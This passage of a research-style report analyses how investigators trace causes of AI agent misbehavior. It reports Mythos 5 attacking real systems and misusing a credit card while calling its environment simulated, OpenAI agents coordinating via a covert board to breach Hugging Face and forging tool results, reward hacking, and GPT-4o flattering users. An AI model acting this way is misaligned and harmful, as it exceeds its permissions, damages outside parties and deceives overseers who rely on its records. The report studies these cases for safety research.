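The newer models mostly explained their restraint by saying that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, but a model trying to look good to an evaluator would write the same thing. Anthropic's replays of its real incidents are somewhat better evidence, because the recorded web pages were genuine. Mythos 5.1 held back in 75–85% of those replays. But a hacking exercise is openly a test, and the model could have suspected that its conduct was being tested too.

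Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to measure whether it knows it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that an early version of Opus 4.5 brought up being evaluated less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked directly. AISI has tried to reduce this awareness by making its tests more realistic. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of awareness, as Lynch and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.5.

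Both explanations are probably partly right. The AISI results can't separate them because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in too many ways. A developer can get closer to an answer by training two copies of one model differently.

### Following the behavior back through training

After finding that the weights matter, the developer can look for the part of training responsible. Anthropic did this for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It wrote 12 scenarios that had led Mythos 5 and other models to reason this way, ran each five times, and had a model grade the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

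It first compared checkpoints from reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 late in RL. Mythos 5's fell from about 5.2 midway through to about 4.1 at the end. Mythos 5's bias was therefore present by the midpoint, and later training reduced it. Finding out when it began would require testing earlier checkpoints.

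The scores are also a reason to doubt how much biased reasoning explains the attacks. Opus 4.6 was among the worst models on this measure, and worse than Mythos 5, yet it caused severe harm in only 21% of Anthropic's exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The bias this test measures probably doesn't fully explain what made Mythos 5 unusual.

Anthropic then had models search the training transcripts. These models flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early attempts at tasks and 2.0% of its late ones. In the largest group of flagged attempts, Mythos 5 knew it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for it.

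A second search looked for the excuse Mythos 5 used in the PyPI incident, that the environment was simulated. The model used this excuse to justify a reckless or dishonest act in about 0.025% of its training attempts. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. In one, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway." The model was right that these environments were simulated. Anthropic suggests that long training in simulations may make models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

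The excuse became less common as training went on. In the affected types of task, it fell from 0.65% of Mythos 5's attempts early in RL to 0.14% late in RL. Anthropic takes the lack of any increase as a sign that the training wasn't consistently rewarding such behavior. A simplified version of the RL update shows why this is reasonable:

$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ (R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(a\mid c;\theta)$$

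Here $R$ is the reward for an attempt and $\bar R$ is the average reward for attempts at the same task. An action becomes more likely when its reward is above that average, so a behavior that was repeatedly rewarded above average should have become more common. However, a few faulty tasks could have rewarded the excuse while the rest discouraged it. Comparing the rewards of attempts with and without the excuse within each task would test this more directly.

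The search results also don't match how the finished models behave. Late in training, Opus 5 used the excuse more often than Mythos 5 (in 0.21% of attempts at such tasks), but it attacked outsiders far less in both groups' tests.

A model can also learn something in one kind of task and apply it in another, which a search for the final behavior would miss. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking (earning rewards in ways the designers didn't intend). It then tested this version and eight standard Claude models in a simplified simulation of the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The altered version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the standard models never did. Training that rewards cheating can therefore lead to cyberattacks. The experiment doesn't show that such training caused Mythos 5's attacks, since Mythos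 5 was one of the eight standard models that never attacked.

### Retraining with something changed

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. It trained one partly on tasks that had been made impossible, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. It trained the other without these tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Because the versions differed in two ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the impossible tasks.

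Anthropic came closer in a later experiment, when it went back to a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL and trained a new copy with a broader set of these alignment tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misbehavior.

This is the best evidence that better training explains some of the newer models' improvement, but it comes from one new training run. Testing the two models more times would measure the difference more precisely, but only further training runs could show how much of it came from chance. The new copy also trained on a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had removed, so its score may exaggerate the effect of the removal.

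The experiment also doesn't fully separate better conduct from evaluation awareness. The new training rewards the model for giving up on impossible tasks, which resemble the tests Anthropic uses to measure misbehavior. This may teach the model to respect limits in general, or to recognize this kind of test. Measuring both copies' evaluation awareness and testing them on tasks that look nothing like the new training would help distinguish these effects.

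Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It lists several likely contributors, including faulty tasks, heavy use of simulations and too little alignment training, but only the last is supported by a retraining experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they couldn't examine the training.

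Retraining a large model for every suspect is too expensive, so researchers sometimes estimate the result instead. An influence estimate predicts how a behavior would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the log probability of the recorded action, $L(z)$ is the model's error on the example, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. A high score means learning from the example moves the weights in a direction that makes the action more likely. In 2023, Anthropic researchers calculated such scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

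The estimate assumes that small changes to the weights have proportional effects and that the rest of the training data stays the same. The second assumption fits RL poorly because the model trains on its own attempts, so removing an early one would change the later ones. Influence scores are therefore more useful for choosing what to leave out of a retraining run than for replacing the run.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

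A developer can sometimes test whether the weights caused a behavior by restoring an earlier model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

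As with Grok, the prompt edit's success isn't enough to establish what caused the behavior. Comparing the old and new versions gives better evidence. The product and its users were largely the same before and after the update, so the new weights were very probably responsible. The update contained several changes, though, and this comparison tests them only as a group.

That May, OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. They included fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. One new reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, OpenAI thought this reward had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made the problem worse in some conversations, though it had no evidence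 of a broad effect.

The account is plausible, since training a model to earn approval rewards flattery. But OpenAI didn't publish results from versions of the model that each left out one of the changes, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed or whether they alone would have caused the problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release also missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. User approval was a poor check on this update because the update had trained the model partly to get that approval.

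## Testing the part played by other agents

A message from another agent reaches the agent under study as text in its context, just as a web page does, so an investigator can edit the message and replay the run. But the other agent also responds to what the agent under study says. If the bird-database agent asks a second agent what to do about the volunteer, the advice depends on how the first agent described her, and it may change if the first agent argues back. Removing the second agent removes the whole conversation, including the replies that the first agent's own messages prompted.

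Peers can also influence an agent without sending it anything.

| Type of influence | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Another agent suggests exposing the volunteer | Replace the suggestion with a neutral message of the same length |
| Shared files | A peer saves a draft accusation in a folder that both agents use | Restore the folder without the draft |
| Leftover accounts | An earlier agent left a blog account logged in | Delete whatever earlier runs created before starting a new one |
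| Imitation | The agent sees that three peers have published accusations | Vary the number of peers that have done so |
| Divided responsibility | Each of several agents assumes that another is checking the facts | Give one agent the whole job, or make one responsible for checking |

Replaying the agent alone shows whether its behavior depended on its peers. If the rate of accusations falls, the investigator can mute one peer at a time to narrow down which one mattered. When two peers give the same advice, muting either one may change nothing because the other still gives it, as can happen with two similar instructions. Replacing a peer's message tests whether its content mattered. Swapping the model behind a peer, while keeping its role and instructions, tests whether the influence depended on that peer's weights.

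### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

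OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own hacking puzzle, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Because of a mistake, many of the puzzles were impossible to solve. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered that they could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used these names as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

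On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files, and another agent posted a copy of the method. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, about 20% were taking part at that point, and the share soon passed 90%.

The board clearly gave agents abilities that they would not have had alone. Near the end of their runs, some agents left behind scripts that would report on the scoring program after the agents had submitted their answers. An agent's own run was over by the time its script reported, so only other agents could use the report. The technique therefore depends on having peers, and we can tell this without a replay.

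It's harder to tell how much peers changed what agents were inclined to do. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. These tags, which the investigators had little time to check, suggest that reports of an opportunity drew in more agents than orders did.

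Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent did not send the email. The first agent might have decided against sending it anyway, so only a replay without the objection could show how much the objection mattered.

There was also no good comparison group. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so we can't tell from them how often agents that never found it would have attacked an outside company. Even a full set of transcripts would not settle this, because the agents that found the board were mostly already looking for a way to cheat.

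The obvious test would be to restart agents from just before they read the messages about the attack, with those messages removed. Wijk and colleagues could not do this for the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%, was still available, so someone could test its response to the messages.

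Copying is also hard to prove among agents that share weights, because they may independently solve the same problem in the same way. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later still, an agent clearly copied the idea: it examined a third agent's mailbox and reasoned that it would adopt the new convention. To an investigator who knew only the dates, all of these would look like one idea spreading.

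### Falsified records

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the puzzles. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command and its apparent result while a different command ran. At least 96 transcripts contain forged tool results, and the true number is probably higher because the automated search missed some known cases.

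The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and setting one up left traces in the transcript. They therefore cast little doubt on the overall account of the attack, but they cast more on claims about a particular agent. If a transcript shows that an agent ran a harmless test and then changed its plan, the output of a command that the transcript doesn't show may have caused the change.

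Tracing influence also requires knowing that the message came before the change in behavior. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack as it spread over a day, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they posted seconds apart.

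The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, attributes the misbehavior to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to use the board. This is good evidence about why agents sought help, but it doesn't measure how the messages affected what they did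 next.

OpenAI also examined the model's training, which the independent investigation did not cover. OpenAI found that the internal model had occasionally used improvised message channels during training and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit developed from training with an official collaboration tool. If so, the board had a large effect partly because the weights made agents ready to work with strangers. Showing the same messages to a copy of the model trained without that tool would test this.

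In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and scaffold from its Codex product. With these, attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the previous rate. This drop came from changing the instructions and scaffold together, and it provides little evidence about the part played by other agents.

The two reports give different accounts of the records. OpenAI says that none of the tool-result tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found forged results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be right if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, or if OpenAI had not observed those cases. Anyone who plans to replay the runs needs to know which record is authentic.

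### When one run affects another

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack. The 95% interval for that rate would be 56% to 61% if each agent had decided independently, but hundreds of them joined after reading the same few posts. The incident is therefore a single observation of how often such a group will attack an outsider. If the agent that found the credentials had crashed a day earlier, the number of agents that joined might have been close to zero, unless another agent had found them instead.

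AISI's cybersecurity exercises had the same problem on a smaller scale. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. According to AISI, later agents found and used these. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 bad runs, but says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

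This weakens an earlier argument about the weights, because the one-in-3,000 odds of Mythos 5 having so many of the bad runs by luck hold only if the runs were independent. Suppose that only four of the bad runs began independently, three of them with Mythos 5, and that the other six followed from what those agents left behind. Mythos 5 would have had at least three of the four by luck about one time in eight. AISI's incident report doesn't say how many of the runs used what earlier agents left behind, so the right figure is unknown. AISI's simulated scenarios are better evidence against Mythos 5, because agents there had no real accounts to leave for one another.

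The confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate changes too. Nine bad runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs are independent. If the runs instead fell into groups of ten that could find each other's leftovers, and outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the formula given for replays that share a branch point shows that the 43 runs would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The interval would then be about 7% to 50%.

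Even the wider interval assumes that the model has a single rate to estimate. Suppose an agent attacks with probability $p$ in a clean environment and with probability $q$ once an earlier attacker has left something useful. If $n$ agents run one after another, and each finds whatever the earlier ones left, the expected share of bad runs is:

$$\bar r_n = q-(q-p)\,\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}$$

With $p$ at 2% and $q$ at 30%, the expected share of agents that attack is 2% for a single run, 4% for a batch of ten, 11% for 43 and 18% for 100. The weights, prompt and task are the same in every case. No agent attacks in 42% of batches of 43, and the rest average about eight attackers. So a result like nine in 43 could come from a model that attacks only 2% of the time when no earlier agent has attacked.

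A statement such as "the model attacks in 21% of runs" is therefore incomplete without a description of what earlier runs left behind. It's better to measure $p$ and $q$ separately, by wiping the environment before each run in one group and planting the same leftovers before each run in the other. If the runs have already happened, the investigator should treat each connected batch as one unit when calculating the interval.

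Groups can also behave differently when their members' average choices are the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave the agents in each group of nine either the same number or nine different numbers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 160 of 216 agents chose option A when their group shared a number, and 158 of 216 did when the numbers differed. But none of the groups that shared a number completed all eight available jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did. The number probably affected which agents chose alike, which the rate for individual agents doesn't show.

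### Teams compared with single agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of dependence by counting each team's whole run as one observation. In the experiment, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals with the data provided, so the agents had to decide which to favor.

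The researchers ran each setup about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. An investigator can't assume that a model that works safely in one team will do so in another.

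Coders in the basic team could not message each other, so they can't have talked each other into anything. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and nobody checks the result. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated the single agent's advantage in the safety score twice, without these three behaviors ($\beta_0$) and with them included in the regression ($\beta_3$):

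$$\text{share explained}=\frac{\beta_0-\beta_3}{\beta_0}=\frac{0.241-0.039}{0.241}\approx 84\%$$

This probably overstates how well the researchers have identified the mechanism. The model that labeled the transcripts had each run's final score, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the runs that went badly, although its instructions warned against this. The researchers also didn't control in which runs the agent tested the program. If the agent was more cautious in some runs for another reason, it may have both tested more and treated more patients in those runs. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

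Changing the team gives stronger evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single agents with every model. That range included single agents whose prompts also stressed safety, so the improvement did not come only from mentioning safety. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The safety document and the responsible coder helped less in the news task, where Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind single agents.

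*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for a shared resource. It compared one coordinator serving everybody, teams whose agents could message each other, and teams whose agents could not. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models, though not every model ran in every scenario.

In scenarios with a shared computing budget, Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator and 30% as a team that could exchange messages. Muting the agents lowered the team's result to 7%. But muting helped in a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments. Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients, compared with 69.5% for teams that could talk. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, so the comparison shows the effect of direct messages, not of peers in general.

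Participation also fell in larger teams. When Sonnet 5 agents shared a computing budget, 66% acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. This looks like diffusion of responsibility again, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

An agent may send a message that never has a chance to influence its recipient. In another environment, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Among team runs that ended in an order, the request was sent to the agent that placed it in 94–99% of runs, depending on the model, but was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47–67%. An investigator who checked only the sender's log would wrongly conclude that the other agent had ignored the request.

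Paliskara and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning teams that had failed to honor the request. With no changes, the reruns succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the success rates rose to 73.1% and 62.3%.

### Effects that pass through other agents

The agent that posted Hugging Face's credentials did only a small part of the damage itself. Most of the damage came from what other agents did in response. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that comes from how particular other agents respond to it.

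Suppose agent B writes that the volunteer fakes her records, and agent C then collects "evidence" that the bird-database agent uses in its article. To measure the effect through C, the investigator first replays the run with B's message and records C's actions. In a second set of replays, B stays silent but C repeats those recorded actions. The comparison is with replays in which B stays silent and C responds to that silence:

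$$\text{effect through } C = E[Y\mid b_0,\,C(b_1)]-E[Y\mid b_0,\,C(b_0)]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the agent publishes an accusation and 0 if it doesn't, $b_1$ means B sends the message, $b_0$ means it doesn't, and $C(b)$ is what C does in each case. If the agent accuses the volunteer in 50% of replays with B's message, 10% without it, and 40% when the message is absent but C acts as though B had sent it, then 30 of the 40 percentage points that the message adds pass through C. The result can differ if B's message stays in place while C's response changes, because the message and the evidence may reinforce each other. C's recorded actions may also refer to a message that is no longer there, which could make the agent suspicious.

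An investigator can measure the total effect of an action by removing it and letting every other agent respond freely, but this can hide a real cause if something else would have produced the same outcome. In the OpenAI incident, the agent that started the main board had an enormous effect through the agents that joined it. But other agents had begun using a different board about five hours earlier, without that agent's knowledge. If an investigator removed the post that started the main board and let every agent continue, the attack might well have happened on the other board.

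Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, score how much each agent's action at each step contributed to an extreme group event in a simulation, such as inflation in an economy, a stock market crash or polarization in a social network. Their software replaces some of the recorded actions with safe ones chosen by experts, keeps the others the same, and recalculates how severe the event becomes. It repeats this for many combinations of actions, then scores each action using Shapley values, a method of dividing a total among its contributors. Adding up the scores by agent or by step shows which agents or steps contributed most.

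To describe the timing, Tang and colleagues find the step $T^*$ by which the accumulated scores exceed 90% of the threshold for an extreme event. If the event happens at step $T$, its latency is:

$$L=\frac{T-T^*}{T}$$

In the simulated economy, $L$ averaged between 0.46 and 0.79, depending on the model. At an $L$ of 0.7, most of the risk had built up in the first third of the run. In the social network, $L$ was close to zero, so the risk appeared just before the event. A small subset of agents typically accounted for most of the risk.

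The method estimates its scores from random samples of combinations. In tests with four agents and five steps, 1,000 samples usually gave estimates very close to the exact values. These tests confirm the arithmetic but not the causal interpretation, which depends on the choice of safe actions and on forcing the other actions to repeat. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, if an investigator removed the post containing the credentials, forced repetition would have hundreds of agents still using credentials that nobody had sent them. The method would therefore assign most of the blame to the agents that carried out the attack and very little to the post that drew them in.

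## Checking the agent's own explanation and its internal activity

Replays show which changes affect an agent's behavior, but an investigator first has to think of a change worth trying. For ideas, investigators often read the reasoning the agent wrote before acting (its chain of thought), pause the run to ask the agent questions, or use tools that interpret its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. This evidence can suggest a cause but doesn't test it, because the investigator hasn't changed anything that might have led to the behavior.

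| Source | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The written reasoning includes whatever led to the action | The model may leave something out, or justify what it would have done anyway |
| Answers from the paused agent | The model knows why it acted and reports this honestly | The wording of the question can change the answer |
| Activation-reading tools | The tool interprets the activations correctly, and what they represent affected the action | The tool may invent details or restate the visible text |

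### The claim Anthropic withdrew

When Anthropic first disclosed its hacking incidents in July 2026, it said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Axios repeated this explanation as fact in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), writing that Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation."

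In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim, which it had based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. It didn't claim the opposite, that the models were lying. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

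The new assessment relied partly on comparing the fresh copies of Mythos 5 with the original run. The copies judged 79% of the tool results to be real, while the original did so in only 1% of its actions. The copies had to say whether the results were real, whereas the original could ignore the question, but excluding the actions where it ignored the question raises the 1% only to about 1.5%.

The copies also didn't see the original prompt, which gave Mythos 5 a reason to expect a simulation. But that reason should count for less as evidence accumulates. For independent pieces of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the odds that the internet is real are:

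$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid \text{real})}{P(e_i\mid \text{simulated})}$$

If the chance that the internet is real starts at 1%, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the chance rises to 2% after one piece and 91% after ten. The evidence in Mythos 5's run wasn't fully independent, since an elaborate simulation would fake many things together, so ten pieces should have raised the chance by less, but still raised it. Yet Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as further evidence of a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

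### Arguments that don't support their conclusion

To assess the quality of the models' arguments, Järviniemi and colleagues asked each model whether the maintainer in the AISI incident was real, then counted how often its answers contained any of 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. The table gives some of Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer, who was in fact real, was simulated.

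| Argument | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for Claude | 90% | Human programmers who use Claude have such files too |
| Computers in the exercise looked up common services such as GitHub | 86% | The lookups have no particular link to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real programmers mention them |
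| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |

An instruction file for Claude is about as likely in a real person's project as in a simulated one, so its ratio in the formula is close to 1 and finding one should barely change the odds.

Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Its invalid arguments also became more frequent as its attack went on. Every invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model's arguments depend on which conclusion would let it finish the task.

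That pattern is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, a model would tend to give worse arguments for "simulated" than for "real," even if it had no motive to prefer either answer. Mythos 5 may also tend to assume that situations are simulated, whether or not this helps it. Researchers could test this with a task that the model is allowed to continue only if a person is real. If Mythos 5 then argued badly for "real," that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning.

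These counts come from answers to questions, although a preliminary look at Mythos 5's chain of thought found similar arguments. In 43–89% of attacking runs, the model's reasoning never mentioned real-world harm. An investigator can't tell whether the model in those runs never considered the harm or considered it without writing it down. Mentioning harm didn't reliably prevent an attack. In some runs, the model reasoned about harm, stopped planning an attack on one target, and later attacked the maintainer.

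Sometimes investigators see only a summary of the agent's reasoning. When Järviniemi and colleagues used summaries, 15–45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task. The researchers think the separate model that writes the summaries produced these refusals. An investigator who attributed them to the agent could wrongly conclude that the agent had recognized the attack as wrong and continued anyway.

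### Questioning a paused agent

Investigators can question an agent about a past run by cutting the transcript at some step, adding a message from a human and sampling the model's answer. Anthropic did this at points throughout the transcript of Mythos 5's run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and it was near zero after the first compaction. An investigator who asked only when the model published the package would have concluded that the possibility had never occurred to it.

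The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 suppresses its concerns when it communicates with humans. But the model may also take a promise of privacy as a hint that it has something to confess. Anthropic could check this with a similarly worded note saying that the operators will read the answer.

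When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it changed its answer and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That is a little too strong, since a model could honestly reconsider, but Mythos 5 had received no new evidence between the two answers, only a request to justify itself.

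A model can also agree with an accusation because it is under pressure. In 75% of its first answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorized to access the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted this authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The internal research model admitted at least some bias in all of its answers, but the question had already described how it was favoring one side. To interpret such admissions, investigators should make the same accusation about a transcript with sound reasoning and see how often the model still agrees.

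### Reading the activations

Anthropic also applied two tools to the models' activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word, such as "perhaps," in a large body of text.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected uncertainty words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set. The NLA descriptions referred to something as real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA described a real one.

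Mythos 5 may therefore have had doubts that it didn't write down. But "real" in an NLA description of a page may mean only that the page worked and looked like Stripe's, and Mythos 5 could have thought that while believing the page was a copy. Running the NLA on a simulated exercise would show how often its descriptions use "real" anyway.

In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing." Anthropic points out an innocent interpretation. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued, so the NLA may only have described the text.

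In a comparison on the research model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This doesn't rule out the innocent interpretation, because the answers where the model stopped contain no argument for continuing. A better comparison would use answers that justify continuing for good reasons, for example in an exercise where the target really is simulated and the model has permission to attack it.

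Anthropic considers the readings inconclusive on their own but notes that they match the follow-up answers. That match adds little evidence if the tools mostly reproduce what the model wrote.

### Whether the tools help to predict behavior

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured how much activation-reading tools add to the transcript. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and investigates it in four steps:

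1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each prompt.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags an unexpected behavior.
3. An investigator agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. It samples new responses after each edit and measures how the rate of the behavior changes.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review. CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold."

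Karvonen and colleagues then gave other models a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and discarded claims in between. With 30 responses per version, the 95% interval for a difference can extend about 25 points either way, so discarding the middle range prevents most mislabeling by chance.

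Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. Besides an NLA, the researchers tested an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labeled features. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor scored a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 for guessing).

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
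|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never connected them. The NLA output explicitly linked the two for only three of the 479 true claims.

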